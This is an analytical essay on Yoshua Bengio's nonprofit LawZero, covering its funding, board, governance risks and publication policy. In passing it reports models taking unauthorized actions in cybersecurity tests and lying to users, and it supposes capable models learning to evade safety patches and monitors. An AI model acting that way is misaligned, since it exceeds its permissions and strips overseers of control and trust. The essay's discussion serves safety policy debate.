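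Wiblin made the case for fixing the worst faults in today's models instead. If the current course carries a 50 percent risk of disaster and these patches cut it to 10 percent, they would achieve four times as much as a perfect method that removed the remaining 10 points. Bengio answered that researchers should do both, and that developing a safe alternative would cost a fraction of what companies now spend. He also doubts that the patches will keep working, because more capable models may learn to evade them. If he is right, the risk left after patching would be higher than 10 percent, and the alternative would be worth more than in Wiblin's comparison.

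Small experiments will not show whether the method works at full scale. A competitive agent built this way would need about as much computing power as the leading models, and Bengio said his nonprofit could not train one. Companies, governments or donors would have to provide billions of dollars.

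## Why put AI development in a nonprofit?

Bengio wants a nonprofit to develop safe AI because he thinks competition pushes companies toward the systems he considers most dangerous. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025, he said that companies were pouring resources into AI agents to "make the fast buck" and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible", according to *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). In his October 2026 letter to AI researchers, Bengio wrote that companies' safety work sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

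### Defenses that benefit everyone

A company has good reason to protect its own customers, who may leave if its agents fail them. It has less reason to pay for defenses that protect everybody else. Suppose five companies sell similar agents, and a monitor that costs $100 million to develop would prevent $300 million of harm to strangers, $60 million from each company's agents. Even if courts make each company pay for all the harm its agents do, a company that develops the monitor only for itself saves $60 million. It will probably spend the $100 million on a more capable agent instead. It could offer to sell the monitor to its four rivals, but they may not want a competitor's software watching their agents. A nonprofit could develop the monitor once and give it to all five.

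A nonprofit may also be easier to trust. The American legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that buyers turn to nonprofits when they can't judge quality, because the people who run a nonprofit can't keep the money saved by cutting corners. A company that buys a monitor for its AI agents would struggle to judge whether the monitor reports honestly.

This reasoning holds even if AI systems never pursue goals of their own, since third parties would still need protection from misused agents. But Bengio's criticism of what companies build would be much weaker, because a more capable agent would mostly be a better product. A nonprofit might then do more good by helping hospitals repair their software than by inventing a new kind of AI.

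### From a network of laboratories to LawZero

In 2023 Bengio proposed to the senators a network of secure laboratories that would develop defenses against malicious users as well as rogue AI. He thought a network would work better than one large center, because its members could pursue different ideas and the work would not depend on any one country. Ideally, neither companies nor governments would run the laboratories. Participating governments would agree on the laboratories' mission and help set their safety rules, and auditors would check that the laboratories followed them. He hoped this oversight would reduce the risk of an arms race, in which each government develops defenses in secret and its rivals suspect it of preparing an attack.

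LawZero is a single laboratory, overseen by its own board rather than by an international body. Bengio began the work that led to it in the spring of 2024, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). When he launched it in June 2025, it had more than 15 researchers. The first donors LawZero named were the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

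These donors and others had given US$30 million by the launch. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. It did not disclose the amount, but its total funding rose to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

Bengio shares the presidency with Sam Ramadori, who previously ran Brainbox AI, a Montreal company that uses AI to manage buildings. Bengio leads the science and Ramadori the operations. In January 2026 LawZero announced a board of six:

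- Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former California Supreme Court justice;
- the historian Yuval Noah Harari;
- Valérie Pisano, the chief executive of Mila, where LawZero began;
- John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce;
- Bengio himself.

Two former prime ministers, Stefan Löfven of Sweden and Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand, sit on LawZero's unpaid advisory council. According to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026), the board and council are responsible for keeping the organization to its mission of developing AI as a global public good.

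Bengio told Goldman that the board would face decisions that were not just technical, such as whom to work with, how to share the results, and how to stop the technology from becoming "a tool of domination". A board of lawyers, executives and historians is well suited to those questions but less suited to questioning the science, since Bengio is its only computer scientist. The board and council, which protect the mission from funders, were also supposed to help raise money during their first year.

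### LawZero's budget

By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff, and Ramadori told Patriquin he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 later. He was also asking the Canadian government for money. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian data center companies Hypertec and 5C, BetaKit (2026) reported. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

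This sum is large for AI safety research but small for AI development. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, it would have spent the government's entire commitment to LawZero in less than a week, and the leading companies' budgets have grown since. If LawZero spent all the money on renting chips, leaving nothing for salaries, it could perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier for compute thresholds. Outside estimates put the largest models of 2025 at several times that amount.

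A company can also raise money by selling shares, which a nonprofit can't do. Investors valued OpenAI at US$852 billion in March 2026, Patriquin reported. At that price, it could raise US$8.5 billion by selling new shares worth 1 percent of the company, about 40 times what the two governments promised LawZero.

LawZero can run its small experiments and build a guardrail with the money it has, so it can be useful without matching these budgets. Bengio wrote in his October letter that he had a plan to secure the billions that a competitive agent would require.

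### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Bengio asked for people as well as money, addressing the letter to researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He conceded that they had real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he did not think their safety work was slowing the race enough. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and told *Time* of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" there. Coxon said colleagues accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of losing control.

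The events of that summer are good evidence for staying. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the letter was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions in cybersecurity tests. Outsiders had been asking for a pause since 2023, with much less effect. However, Fortune added that both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models, so the staff had delayed the companies' work without changing their plans.

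This debate began long before Bengio's letter. In an online exchange titled *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, one participant argued against the usual reasons for staying. Some people hope that a company's internal politics will improve, but the participant replied that competition had so far made them worse. Others want to be able to expose wrongdoing later, but the participant thought they could already report plenty, such as the copying of personal and copyrighted data without permission. These replies apply much more strongly to people who stay and keep quiet than to those who signed the July letter.

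The effect of a resignation also depends on who takes the job next. Suppose a safety team has 50 members, 20 of whom would object to a dangerous release. If those 20 resign and the company replaces them with people like the other 30, nobody will object next time. The same 20 people would increase LawZero's staff by half. A small number of departures might therefore help LawZero more than they hurt safety at the companies, especially if those who left had felt they had no influence. A large number would be harder to justify. LawZero expects to have room for about 60 more people in the next year, so it couldn't employ most of those who signed the July letter.

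Mass resignations might still slow the companies down, but mainly if the people who make agents more capable also resigned. Those people have much less reason to stay than safety researchers, since they can't usually claim that their work restrains the company.

Some researchers who leave over safety may end up speeding up the AI race. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020, partly over how it handled safety, and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Bengio argues that LawZero and similar groups can stay out of the race because they "answer to no shareholders".

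### Does nonprofit status protect the mission?

OpenAI also began as a nonprofit without shareholders, founded in 2015 by Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it decided it needed billions of dollars and set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept legal control and used it to fire Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days.

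OpenAI later proposed to reduce the nonprofit's control over the business, arguing that it needed a more conventional structure to raise capital. Musk sued to stop it. Critics warned that nobody could sue if the new company put profit ahead of its mission, according to *“Godfather” of AI calls out latest models for lying to users* (2025). Bengio said in the same article that he had no confidence OpenAI would keep to its mission, and that nonprofits lack the "misaligned incentive" of today's companies. After negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI completed a compromise in October 2025. A nonprofit foundation still appoints the company's board, but it received only about a quarter of the shares, and the cap on returns is gone.

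Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, but its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. A trust whose members may not own Anthropic stock elects most of the board. This is meant to keep some power away from people who would profit from taking more risk. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic also has to sell its current models to pay for the next ones, whoever chooses its directors.

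LawZero avoids the most obvious of these problems, because nobody owns shares that would rise in value if it abandoned its mission. But OpenAI's nonprofit lost much of its power because it needed money and staff that other people could withdraw, and LawZero has similar needs. If the full C$300 million arrives, governments will have supplied about 85 percent of LawZero's announced funding. If it employed 100 people at a cost of $250,000 each a year, its earlier donations would pay them for less than a year and a half, even if it had not spent any of that money yet.

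LawZero chose nonprofit status partly to avoid government pressure, but Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the September funding as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms". Canada and Germany had identified LawZero's field as an area for cooperation in February, when they launched an alliance to strengthen their own AI capacity and depend less on foreign technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). These aims are reasonable for governments, but they are national interests, which in 2023 Bengio wanted to keep out of this research.

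LawZero's mission could easily conflict with a funder's interests. If Scientist AI turned out to be excellent at finding software flaws, its mission would be to help everyone repair them, but a government that had paid for the system might ask to keep some flaws secret for its spies to use. Having two governments as funders helps a little, since each may object to the other's demands, and having many would help more. More than 25 governments fund the European Molecular Biology Laboratory under a treaty, in shares based on national income, so none of them can close it by withdrawing. The network Bengio proposed in 2023 would have been closer to that model.

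Two of LawZero's private donors have also funded AI developers. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. These ties don't show that either donor has influenced LawZero, and both have long supported AI safety research. But the ties make it harder to describe the organization as independent of the industry.

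LawZero also plans to earn money from sales, which a nonprofit may do as long as it doesn't distribute the profits to owners. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build its method into their models. The buyers of its guardrail may include companies whose agents it considers dangerous. If LawZero's guardrail blocked 5 percent of an agent's actions and a rival's blocked 1 percent, companies would prefer the rival's unless a regulator or an insurer required the stricter one, and LawZero would be tempted to loosen its own. Ramadori said that if other models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles in this place," but LawZero would face a harder problem if nobody bought it while other models were still unsafe.

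### What LawZero publishes

Bengio asked the senators for open research on AI safety and governance, and for research on countermeasures against rogue AI and malicious users, with some of the countermeasures classified. Secrecy makes sense for some defenses because attackers can work around the ones they know about, as spammers do when they learn which words a filter blocks. A paper on a monitor's blind spots could also end up in the training data of the AI agents it monitors.

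But classified research is hard for outsiders to check. If a laboratory reports that its secret monitor catches 99 percent of attacks, they can't repeat the test. Security clearances would also exclude many foreign scientists, which would be awkward for a network spread over several countries. Bengio did not say who would decide what to classify, or whether the laboratories would share their secrets with each other.

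So far LawZero has worked mostly in the open. The July 2026 paper on Scientist AI includes the full proofs, the assumptions behind them and proposals for experiments that could show them wrong. LawZero's research page also has a non-technical overview and a study of existing language models, but no rule on what LawZero will withhold. Some unpublished work, such as the work on agents that Bengio mentioned in 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio on making AI honest and safe*, may be unfinished rather than withheld.

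If LawZero publishes its method, a company could use it to build a predictor and then turn that predictor into an agent without the guardrail. Keeping the method secret would prevent that, but it would also keep companies from adopting the safe version, and LawZero can't make the industry safer unless they do.

The trained models will be harder still to release, because anyone who downloaded one could remove the guardrail. LawZero could publish its small experimental models, which would let other researchers repeat its comparisons at little risk. But under Bengio's 2023 licensing proposal, LawZero could not post a highly capable Scientist AI publicly, and researchers who doubted its safety would need a license to examine it.
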